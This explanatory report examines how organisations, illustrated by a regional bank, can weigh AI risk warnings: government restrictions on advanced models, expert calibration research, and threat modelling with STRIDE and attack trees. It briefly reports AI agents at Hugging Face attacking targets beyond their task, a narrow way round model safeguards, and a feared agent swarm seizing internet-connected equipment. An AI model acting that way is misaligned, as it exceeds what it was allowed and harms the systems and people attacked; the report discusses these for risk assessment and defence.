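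Delay in April meant losing valuable warning time, because almost none of the flaws that Mythos had found had been fixed and other developers were likely to build similar models. The harm from waiting is much less clear in June. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen, without any trick. If so, a few days of testing before the restriction would have added little to the risk the public already faced.

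Even if delay could do serious harm, that justifies only a short restriction at first. Suppose testing a report of danger takes three days, switching the model off costs £1 million a day, and three days of attacks with a dangerous model would cost £60 million. If the model comes back on after three days when the report proves false, switching it off is better than leaving it on during the tests as long as the report has more than about a 5% chance of being right (60p > 3(1 − p), where p is that chance). If a false report keeps the model off for 18 days, the chance has to be above about 23% (60p > 18(1 − p)). Officials acting on a weak report therefore have good reason to set an early date for reviewing their decision. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, applied "until further notice".

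### The case against

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that improvisation will work worse for later dangers than it did for Mythos. They expect officials either to crack down, because they have prepared nothing milder, or to have no choice but to accept the danger. The events of June support some of their complaints more than others.

They say first that spur-of-the-moment decisions tend to rest on thin evidence and political chance. Anthropic's statement fits this. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way round the safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already public. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a method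 that broadly defeated them.

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play the problem down, and the government published nothing to counter its account. So officials certainly explained their decision badly, and they probably had little evidence for it, though that has not been proven. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Commerce which technical tests it had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, under what conditions it would lift the restriction, and who would decide. A set procedure would have required officials to answer most of these questions before they sent their letter.

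Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the government's review depended at least as much on good relations as on safety. In March, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI had no such quarrel in June but was restricted too, which counts somewhat against the suspicion. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties. Without published criteria, neither the companies nor officials could show whether there was a bad reason for any difference in treatment.

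Their charge of overreaction is harder to judge. Shutting down a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users because of a narrow flaw looks excessive, and Anthropic said the same standard would halt nearly all new models. But the government may have been careful, since it acted on a serious warning and lifted the restriction after 18 days of checking. The letter set no test for lifting the restriction, which is better evidence of overreaction than the decision to restrict the product.

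Another complaint is that officials deal only with what comes to their notice. The June restrictions began when one company happened to contact the government about one model. Officials may have checked competing models for the same weakness, but they have not said so. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that focusing on public releases misses what companies do with models internally. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

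Finally, improvised restrictions may discourage companies from reporting dangers. If a developer finds that its next model could help someone design a biological weapon, and no law requires it to tell the government, its executives may keep quiet for fear of an order like the one against Anthropic in June. The visible evidence so far suggests otherwise, since OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government two weeks after that order and later submitted its next model, Astra, in a process that Altman called "productive". But a company that kept quiet would leave no such evidence, so these cases cannot show whether the restrictions discourage reporting. California's rule on reporting risks from internal use removes part of the problem.

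Leicht and Phillips-Robins want some decisions to be made without waiting for Congress. They propose that the government's small AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should expand and develop tests in advance, particularly for open-source models, whose safeguards attackers can remove. The centre has since struggled to keep up its existing work. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

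### Whether the warning bought time

Defenders of the government's response can reply that the early alarm gave people time to repair their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept much of this. Firms such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos privately to find and fix flaws, and may have needed only a few weeks' head start. Reuters reported that large banks also sped up their repairs.

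Most of that time came from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Hassett said the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out", but Anthropic had limited the release when it announced the model, on the same day as the bank meeting. The meeting passed the warning to banks without access to Mythos and made their chief executives take it seriously. It may well have sped up their repairs, though its effect cannot be separated from that of the flaws that firms with access found and shared.

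The benefit also depends on how quickly defenders can use the time. A software company can write and distribute a fix in days or weeks. Governments facing a new pathogen need vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and outbreak detection systems, which take far longer to prepare. An alarm about a model that could help design a pathogen would come too late for most of this work, however quickly officials met.

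An earlier improvised decision shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a delay helped. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It had no safety framework at the time and called the decision an experiment. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. By August two other researchers had trained and published a model of similar size. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI had at least used the time to collect evidence, and had reconsidered its decision at each release.

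### The advice to banks and other firms

In April, Sullivan & Cromwell told companies to keep a complete inventory of their devices and programs so they can install patches quickly, check the security of their software vendors, separate their systems so that a break-in to one does not spread to the others, and invest in detecting attacks. Covington's advice, written after the June order, covers eight areas, including briefings for the board, contracts that require vendors to fix flaws in time, and a plan for what to tell customers. In May, New York's financial regulator had also written to the firms it supervises to stress the heightened risk.

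Sullivan & Cromwell lists sensible precautions but does not say which a company should take first, when to start or how much is enough. The regional bank could accept every item and still not know whether to take its old payment system offline this week. Covington comes closer to a procedure by telling firms to decide how they will rank flaws for repair and who will handle an incident. But it leaves the ranking to them, as advice to companies of every kind probably must.

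The bank could turn the advice about repairs into a one-page procedure. Whenever a vendor reports a serious flaw, the head of IT lists the affected systems within a day. If one of them is open to the internet and no repair will be ready within three days, she disconnects it, unless that would cut customers off from their accounts for more than four hours. In that case the chief operating officer, or a named deputy if he is away, decides whether to disconnect it and writes down the reason.

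## Deference to prominent voices

The bank's one-page procedure starts when a vendor reports a flaw. But much of what its executives hear about AI comes from interviews, essays and posts by well-known people, which never mention the bank's software. When one of these people warns of a danger, the chief executive can ask her staff whether it applies to the bank. She can treat the warning as evidence and raise her estimate of the risk. Or she can defer to the person, accepting the warning without checking it and doing whatever they recommend.

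A warning can be a good reason to check for a danger even if its source is unreliable. Suppose checking a bank's systems takes an engineer half a day, costs £300, and would prevent a loss of £1 million if the danger is real. The check is worth making even if the warning has only a one in a thousand chance of being right.

A warning is evidence of danger only if the person giving it would be less likely to do so if there were no danger. Suppose the chief executive of a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will soon use an AI model against banks like hers. A famous commentator then warns of this. If he would warn in 90% of the cases where the danger is real, but also in 60% of the cases where it is not, her estimate should rise only to about 14%. If he would warn in only 5% of the harmless cases, it should rise to about 67%. His fame doesn't affect the calculation unless famous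 people raise fewer false alarms. She also shouldn't count three warnings as three pieces of evidence if all three commentators are repeating the same company announcement.

### The argument for following prominent people

An organisation that cannot assess a capability itself might conclude that it will do best by adopting the estimate of the most prominent person it can find. Its reasons would be that prominent people know more about the field than others do, and that people who know more make better estimates.

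There is some justification for deferring to experts. They generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do, and weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn the next day whether they were right. But this doesn't help an organisation choose which of several experts to follow, and even experts have had little chance to learn from their mistakes about a capability that appeared last month.

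The argument also leads to contradictory conclusions when prominent people disagree. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about AI's dangers, but LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A chief executive who follows the most eminent researcher she knows of will be alarmed or reassured depending on which of the three she happened to read.

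### Status and accuracy in six workshops

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether the experts their peers rate most highly are also the most accurate. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for professionals in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. In all, 123 people gave answers, some with 40 years' experience and others with almost none.

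The participants first briefly described their training and work, taking about a minute each in some workshops. Each participant then privately rated everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's subject. The researchers defined each person's status as the average rating they received from the others.

Participants then answered five to ten factual questions. The researchers had taken the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants privately wrote down the lowest and highest realistic values, their best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the truth. They then saw the whole group's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator and privately answered again, though some participants in two workshops skipped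 the discussion. In the Delphi procedure, experts also revise their estimates after seeing other people's.

To compare answers in different units, the researchers rescaled the group's answers and the true answer to each question so that the lowest value was 0 and the highest was 1. They then measured each person's average distance from the truth on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one extreme guess from dominating the score.

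The ratings correlated with experience in every workshop, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. People also rated themselves much as others rated them, even in groups where most had never met. The correlations with publications and qualifications were less consistent, and each was statistically significant in only two workshops. Status was a poor guide to accuracy, as these correlations between status and error show. A negative number means that people with higher status were more accurate.

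| Workshop | People compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Accuracy improved after the discussion in all six workshops. The group's average answer was then at least about as accurate as the most highly rated member's in every workshop except the risk analysis workshop, where that member did slightly better. This comparison favours the groups, however, because the researchers used the top-rated member's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it.

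Despite these results, status may help a little, though far less than the participants expected. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, and the one from the risk analysis workshop fell just short. Five of the six correlations after discussion suggest that status helps, though one of them is practically zero. The average of the six, with more weight given to larger groups, is about −0.18. At that value, status would account for about 3% of the differences in error between people.

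The workshop questions also had answers that somebody already knew. A long career might help more in judging what criminals will do with a new AI model, or it might lead someone to rely on outdated assumptions. And the participants were rating colleagues in the same room, whereas the bank's chief executive knows the famous researcher only from the news.

Each group included at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find such people is to test them. Burgman later worked with the US intelligence service on a forecasting project in which five groups of researchers took part independently. According to the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, he said all five found that past performance on similar questions indicated how well a person would judge unknown facts, but experience, publications and status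 did not.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to do this testing. Governments and researchers have since used it to study nuclear safety and the spread of animal diseases, and during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

An analyst first writes calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For example, the bank could ask how many of the serious flaws its vendor disclosed last year were exploited by criminals within 30 days. Each expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts use the same format to answer the questions the bank actually cares about.

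The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where the expert's numbers imply they should, with about 90% of them between the low and the high number. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can avoid being wrong by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

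Suppose two consultants answer ten calibration questions. The first gives narrow ranges, and the true value falls below three of them, above three and inside four. His statistical accuracy is about 0.002. The second gives wider ranges that contain nine of the ten true values, split almost evenly above and below her middle estimates, and her statistical accuracy is about 0.68. An expert's weight is based on statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness, so even if his answers are twice as informative as hers, she gets more than 99% of the weight. If he is the one who appears on television, a bank that followed him for that reason would have relied on the less accurate consultant.

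Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi collected 49 studies that had used the method since 2006 in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019). Only 133 of the 516 experts, about a quarter, passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, although most panels had one or two who did. They then tested whether weighting experts by their performance on some of the calibration questions improved the combined answers to the others. With ten questions, for example, they set the weights from eight, scored the combined answers on the remaining two, and repeated this for all 45 choices of eight. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination scored higher overall than one that counted every expert equally.

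The gain came from informativeness. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower with the weights, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Weighting therefore gives a more precise but slightly less well-calibrated answer. An organisation that mainly fears a surprise might prefer equal weights, which keep more of the unusual opinions.

The researchers also tested whether good scores were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, the average accuracy of two or three of the 49 real panels should have been in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but this happened in 20. Some experts do seem to be persistently better than others. Cooke and his co-authors were testing Cooke's own method, and other specialists, such as Robert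 Winkler, have questioned whether performance weights are superior. But the calibration questions had true answers, so the test did not depend on the researchers' opinion of the experts.

Agreement among experts is not a substitute for testing their accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts. Experts whose ranges tended to contain or miss the true value when everyone else's did were more accurate than their colleagues in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in panels that were not. An organisation therefore cannot take consensus as a sign of accuracy unless it already has reason to think that the panel is good.

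Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than bigger crowds. Group averages did well in Burgman's workshops, but the workshops measured error differently. Cooke used percentage error, so one extreme guess can ruin an average. If nine experts guess about 100 and a tenth guesses a million, the average is about 100,000. The workshops used a logarithmic score, which limits the damage from such a guess. Cooke also found that combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty and taking the middle of the result worked far better than averaging their single best guesses.

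A full study takes time and needs an analyst comfortable with statistics, so the regional bank could not run one in a week. It could instead put ten questions from last year's records to the three consultants it may hire. But people found most of last year's flaws, so a consultant who does well on this test may understand human attackers and still misjudge what a model will do, and calibration questions about the new model don't have answers yet.

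### Fame and forecasting

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran the best-known study of experts' predictions. He asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events and followed the results for almost 20 years. On average they did only slightly better than chance, according to an account from Marquette University Law School. Doctorates, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference, and the more famous experts did worse than the unknown ones.

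In *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues "far from the limelight". Journalists and television producers prefer guests who make a strong, simple case, so a researcher who keeps saying "it depends" is less likely to become famous. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident. If this is how people become prominent, a chief executive who learns about AI from the news will hear from unusually confident people.

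People often overstate these findings. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts forecast badly, but others did worse and simple statistical rules did better. The study therefore doesn't justify ignoring experts in favour of one's own hunches. Tetlock also studied forecasts about politics and economics, often years ahead. A well-known security researcher who reports that a model broke into a test system is describing something she saw, so overconfidence is a smaller problem there than in her prediction of what criminals will do next year.

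### Insiders and people close to the problem

A better argument for deference is that employees of AI companies see models that nobody outside has used. An outsider who insists on checking their reasons may have to wait until the model is on sale. When the US Treasury and Federal Reserve warned the bank chiefs about Mythos in April, almost nobody at the meeting could have tested it.

Insiders have given many warnings in 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for government support for ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe. But Coxon's sentence doesn't include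 the observations behind the belief, so an outsider can only accept or reject it.

Tetlock's result on classified information suggests that access to it improves forecasts less than one might expect. Access to inside information may matter more in AI, where testing an unreleased model can directly settle whether it can do something. An insider who says "our next model completed this attack in nine runs out of ten" has information the bank lacks. If he adds that criminals will ruin small banks within a year, he is also guessing about criminals and banks, which the bank's own fraud team may know more about.

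Outsiders can now check some of what insiders see. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started work by November. The public still has to trust somebody, but these evaluators don't have to accept the company's description of its models without checking it. The arrangement is voluntary, but Amodei wants the law to require it.

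Another defence of deference draws on organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations. In their book *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe find that these organisations let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions in an emergency, whatever that person's rank. Weick and Sutcliffe call this deference to expertise.

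This supports deferring to someone, but often not to anyone famous. The engineer who maintains the bank's old payment system knows that it can be off from midnight to four without any customer noticing. Neither the chief executive nor a Turing Award winner knows that. But her authority is limited to what she works with, and she may know nothing about AI models. The bank would do well to accept her word on the payment system and look elsewhere for an estimate of how likely an attack is.

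The same limit applies to eminent scientists. LeCun considers the July break-in at Hugging Face "totally preventable" because OpenAI had badly designed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain its agents. He may be right, but he won his prize for work on neural networks, and sandbox design is a question for security engineers.

### Amodei's warning and its critics

The most prominent warning of 2026 came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the world's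 internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Critics quickly pointed to his interests. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving because a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors catching up. He added that talk of danger is useful publicity before a company goes public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that if Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were really dangerous, the companies could slow down on their own without seeking special treatment from regulators.

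Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Several people have given up jobs at AI companies to give the same warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

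This is a good answer to the charge that Amodei invented the danger to make money. It does not show that he is right, since people can be sincerely mistaken for many years. It also does not rule out that commercial interests influenced the details of his plan, such as which companies would have to slow down and when.

The warning could also have hurt Anthropic. It came just as the company was preparing to sell shares, and the banks handling the sale might have lowered the price or postponed it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. A warning that costs the speaker money is stronger evidence than one that earns it, because fewer people would give it without believing it. Amodei's warning might have cost Anthropic money or earned it. The company went ahead with the sale in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, a figure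 from *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column hostile to the company. Nobody can tell what the valuation would have been without the warning.

The sceptics also have financial interests. LeCun has his own company, AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion. It works on models of the physical world, which LeCun expects to become central to AI as language models like Anthropic's lose their dominant role. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), he worries more about large companies using regulation to shut out small ones than about extinction. Strict rules could hurt a young company like his. Mark Zuckerberg, who also opposes an industry-wide slowdown, runs Meta, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the bank ignored everyone with money at stake, it would lose the views of most people, on both sides of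 the argument, who have worked with the most capable models.

Organisations do better to separate each person's statements into claims and ask how that person's interests could affect each one. Amodei and LeCun disagree about what happened at Hugging Face. LeCun says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, while Amodei says they attacked targets outside their task. The records of the agents' instructions and actions can largely settle this, regardless of either man's interests. Amodei's claim that AI has sped up since the summer is harder for outsiders to check, but the new evaluators may be able to.

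Amodei's call for a slowdown is partly a judgement about who should hold power, and his technical knowledge gives him no special authority on that question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects that an industry should not regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. This objection would stand even if Amodei were right about every technical fact.

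Neither man's prediction is easy to score. Amodei said that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet within a year. If that doesn't happen by September 2027, he can still say that it could have. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about extinction, and only extinction could prove him wrong. If they had given probabilities for smaller events, such as another AI agent breaking into an outside company before a certain date, the bank could begin to learn which of them to believe.

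## Threat modelling as a routine

What the bank should do next depends less on Amodei and LeCun's general disagreement about AI than on details of its own network, such as whether someone who broke into its website could reach the old payment system. Threat modelling starts from such details, which the organisation's own staff mostly know. The practice comes from computer security, and Microsoft employees did much of the early work on it between about 1999 and 2012.

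### The four questions

Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains a set of questions that he developed between 2006 and 2014, partly while working at Microsoft:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The common methods in the industry all build on these questions, according to Shostack, who now sells training in them.

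Shostack deliberately asks "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?" "Building" would push a team to analyse the whole system, including old parts that nobody plans to change, whereas "working on" limits the analysis to what the team can still change easily. A whiteboard sketch is often enough to answer the question. Each team looks at its own part, which keeps the work short, but two teams can both miss a threat that arises only where their parts meet. Shostack accepts this risk because the wider the analysis, the smaller the share of it anyone can act on.

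Asking "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument about what counts as a threat, and executives can answer it as well as engineers. In answer to the third question, a team can fix a problem, drop the feature that causes it, pass the risk to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. Shostack does not count the repairs as part of threat modelling, because counting them would make the method look slow. This is reasonable, but an organisation estimating the routine's cost has to include them.

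Shostack's last question began as a check that the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and reported them. He now also asks staff whether they would do the exercise again, and whether outside tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. Another guide leaves the question out on the grounds that teams can deal with it elsewhere. Shostack keeps it because teams tend not to look back at their work.

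### STRIDE

Microsoft's STRIDE technique helps people who can't think of anything that might go wrong by giving them six kinds of threat to look for. The initials of the six threats make up the name.

| Kind of threat | What happens | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another person or program | A criminal logs in with an employee's stolen password |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | A criminal alters the account number on a payment |
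| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | An employee denies approving a payment, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees private information | A criminal copies customers' records |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a system unavailable | A flood of traffic keeps customers off the website |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | A visitor to the website takes control of its server |

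An analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems involved, the programs, the data stores, and the data flows between them. Which of the six threats apply depends on the type of element. Programs are open to all six, outside people to spoofing and repudiation, and data stores and flows to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For each combination of element and threat, the analyst works through a checklist of more specific threats and records those that could apply to the system.

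The number of combinations grows quickly. A diagram with one outside user, two programs, one database and five data flows already has 32 (2 + 12 + 3 + 15), each with its own checklist. Analysts therefore often treat similar elements as one, so they consider eavesdropping once instead of separately for each data flow.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier proposed drawing an attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it underneath. The tree shows how an attacker would combine threats, which a list doesn't.

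His example is a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so an OR joins them. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar has to listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so an AND joins these steps. The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value, such as its cost, and works upwards. An OR takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND adds up the costs of its steps.

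Making one attack harder helps only until another becomes the easiest. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the safe's combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until the bribe would cost $80,000, the burglar switches to another method, presumably threats, which costs $60,000.

Trees can also combine probabilities. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of reaching the bank's payment system with a stolen password and an independent 5% chance of reaching it through the website. Both routes fail in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases, so at least one works in 14.5%. Adding 10% and 5% would give 15%, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both routes work.

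When every step of an attack must succeed, the chances of the steps multiply. If a criminal has a 20% chance of breaking into the website and then a 25% chance of getting from there to the payment system, the whole route has a 5% chance of success. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) uses the chance of the second step given that the first has already happened, which matters when the steps depend on each other. If the same administrator's password opens both systems, a criminal who has used it to break into the website will almost certainly reach the payment system too, so the route's chance of success is close to 20%.

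Engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, for accidental failures. According to *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), the value of an OR in a fault tree is the chance that at least one branch occurs, whereas in an attack tree it is the chance of the most likely branch. For the bank, these are 14.5% and 10%. The lower figure suits an attacker who has one attempt and chooses the best route. The bank faces many attackers in a year, who will try both routes between them, so it should use the higher figure. Other analysts care more about the cheapest or most damaging attack, and *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) treats these as typical measures too.

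Schneier found that people often worry about the wrong branch of an attack tree. Users of PGP, a program for encrypting email, argued about key length, even though recording what the victim typed was much easier than breaking even a short key. He recommends recalculating the tree when an attack gets easier, as happens when a new capability appears.

### The bank's threat model

Suppose the bank's staff spend a morning on the four questions. They draw a whiteboard diagram of the customers, the website, the old payment system, the vendor's account software and the employees who log in from home. They want to protect customers' money, customers' records and the bank's ability to make payments on time. They use STRIDE to find threats to all three, then start with an attack tree for the theft of money.

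To steal money, a criminal must reach the payment system and then get a false payment past the bank's checks. The staff make rough guesses for the coming year without the new AI model (all the numbers here are invented). They think there is a 20% chance that someone breaks in through a flaw in the website, and a 25% chance that the intruder then reaches the payment system. They also think there is a 20% chance that someone steals an employee's password, which would work from outside half the time. This gives a 5% chance of reaching the payment system through the website and a 10% chance with a stolen password, or 14.5% by at least one route. The checks stop four out of five false payments, which leaves a 2.9% chance of theft.

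The AI model makes it easier to find flaws in the website. It may also help a criminal get further inside, since Mythos was reportedly good at combining minor weaknesses. The staff raise the chance of finding a flaw to 60% and the chance of then getting further inside to 50%, which makes the website route 30% overall. They leave the password route at 10%, because finding software flaws does not help much with stealing passwords. The chance that somebody reaches the payment system by either route is now 37%, and the chance of theft is 7.4%.

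They then compare three defences. A second login step, such as a code sent to an employee's phone, would reduce a stolen password's chance of working from 50% to 5%. Separating the website from the payment system would reduce an attacker's chance of getting from one to the other to 5%. If a second employee had to approve large payments, only 5% of false payments would get through.

| Defence added | Yearly chance of theft without the AI model | With the AI model |
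|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Second login step | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Separating the systems | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Second approval of large payments | 0.7% | 1.9% |

Before the AI model, a second login step would have helped more than separating the systems. Now separation helps much more, because the website has become the likelier way in. The staff can rely on this ranking even if their estimates are poor, because each defence cuts the chance of a break-in by the route it protects to a tenth of the new figure. Separation therefore helps more as long as the website route is likelier than the password route, whether the chance of a break-in through the website is 30% or 15%.

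Second approval does best in both columns because every theft on the tree has to pass that step. It also protects against theft through routes into the payment system that aren't on the tree. But it doesn't protect customers' records, and it won't keep payments running if someone shuts the system down. The bank could therefore start with second approval, which it can introduce within days, and then separate the systems.

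The vendor's software is harder to judge because, as Shostack points out, people who did not create a system have less information about it. The staff can write down their assumptions, for example that the vendor repairs serious flaws within a week, and ask the vendor to confirm them. To answer the fourth question, they could hire a tester a month later to try to get from the website to the payment system.

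### The New York City study

The best-known field study of threat modelling, *The Battle for New York* by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, took place in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 of the 67 people who worked there, none of whom had used threat modelling before. The participants took a one-hour class, where they practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*. Each then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job with a researcher present.

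The method comes from military strategy. Staff name their long-term aim, list everything that supports it, and identify the one asset on which the rest depends, called the centre of gravity. They ask what this asset does, what it requires to do that, and how each of those requirements could fail to be met. Then they work out who or what could cause the failure and plan a defence. At the regional bank, the asset might be the payment system, which needs electricity, a network connection and the one engineer who understands it, so the list of threats would include her resignation as well as hackers.

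The participants took 37 minutes on average and proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33% of the measures were new to the organisation, 31% improved on existing ones, and 36% were already in place. Stevens and colleagues describe the first two groups, 64% of the total, as new and unimplemented. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they described, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants said they were using ideas from the method in their daily work.

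Within 120 days, Cyber Command had put several of the measures into practice, with these results:

- It installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring. They detected 541 attempted intrusions, of which 59 were critical, and staff dealt with them.
- It added a second login step to 80 accounts. This stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- It paid outside researchers to look for flaws in one web service for 24 hours. Seventeen took part and found three, which staff repaired.

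The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the method caused all of these results. Sensors on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines would have detected intrusions regardless of who suggested installing them. The 541 attempts show that the machines needed protection, and the engineer in charge of the sensors believed that any of the attempts could have succeeded without the sensors. But the attempts don't show that Cyber Command would have left the machines unmonitored without the training. The five accounts are stronger evidence that a defence worked, because the attackers had presumably got past the password before failing at the new login step.

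Other explanations fit the results too. The participants were volunteers who knew the purpose of the study, and they may have been keener than their colleagues. They also spent up to an hour with a researcher thinking about their own work, while their leaders took an interest, and this may have helped them regardless of the method. Seven said the method only rearranged ideas they already had. A month later, only 13 of the 25 could pick out a "critical capability" from three options, so some had adopted the habit without mastering the terms. A better test would have given another 25 employees the same time with a researcher to list improvements in any way they liked.

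After two hours of training, ordinary security staff proposed sensible defences, and Cyber Command quickly adopted many of them. Most were well known, such as a second login step, but Cyber Command had not been using them even though it complied with the official standards. This suggests that the main problem was that nobody had compared what they knew with their own systems, rather than a lack of knowledge.

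### What STRIDE finds and misses

Researchers running a laboratory study can prepare an answer key, which lets them measure how accurately participants identify threats in a way a field study cannot. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reports on 57 master's students at the University of Leuven who applied STRIDE to an online newspaper system, working in teams over three successive years of a course. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the STRIDE checklists applied to the system and marked the students' reports.

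In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time they spent writing them up. Of the threats they listed, 19% were wrong, and they missed 64% of the threats on the key. In the third year, four teams analysed a version that already had some security features. They found 0.5 correct threats an hour, 24% of the threats they listed were wrong, and they missed 69% of those on the key.

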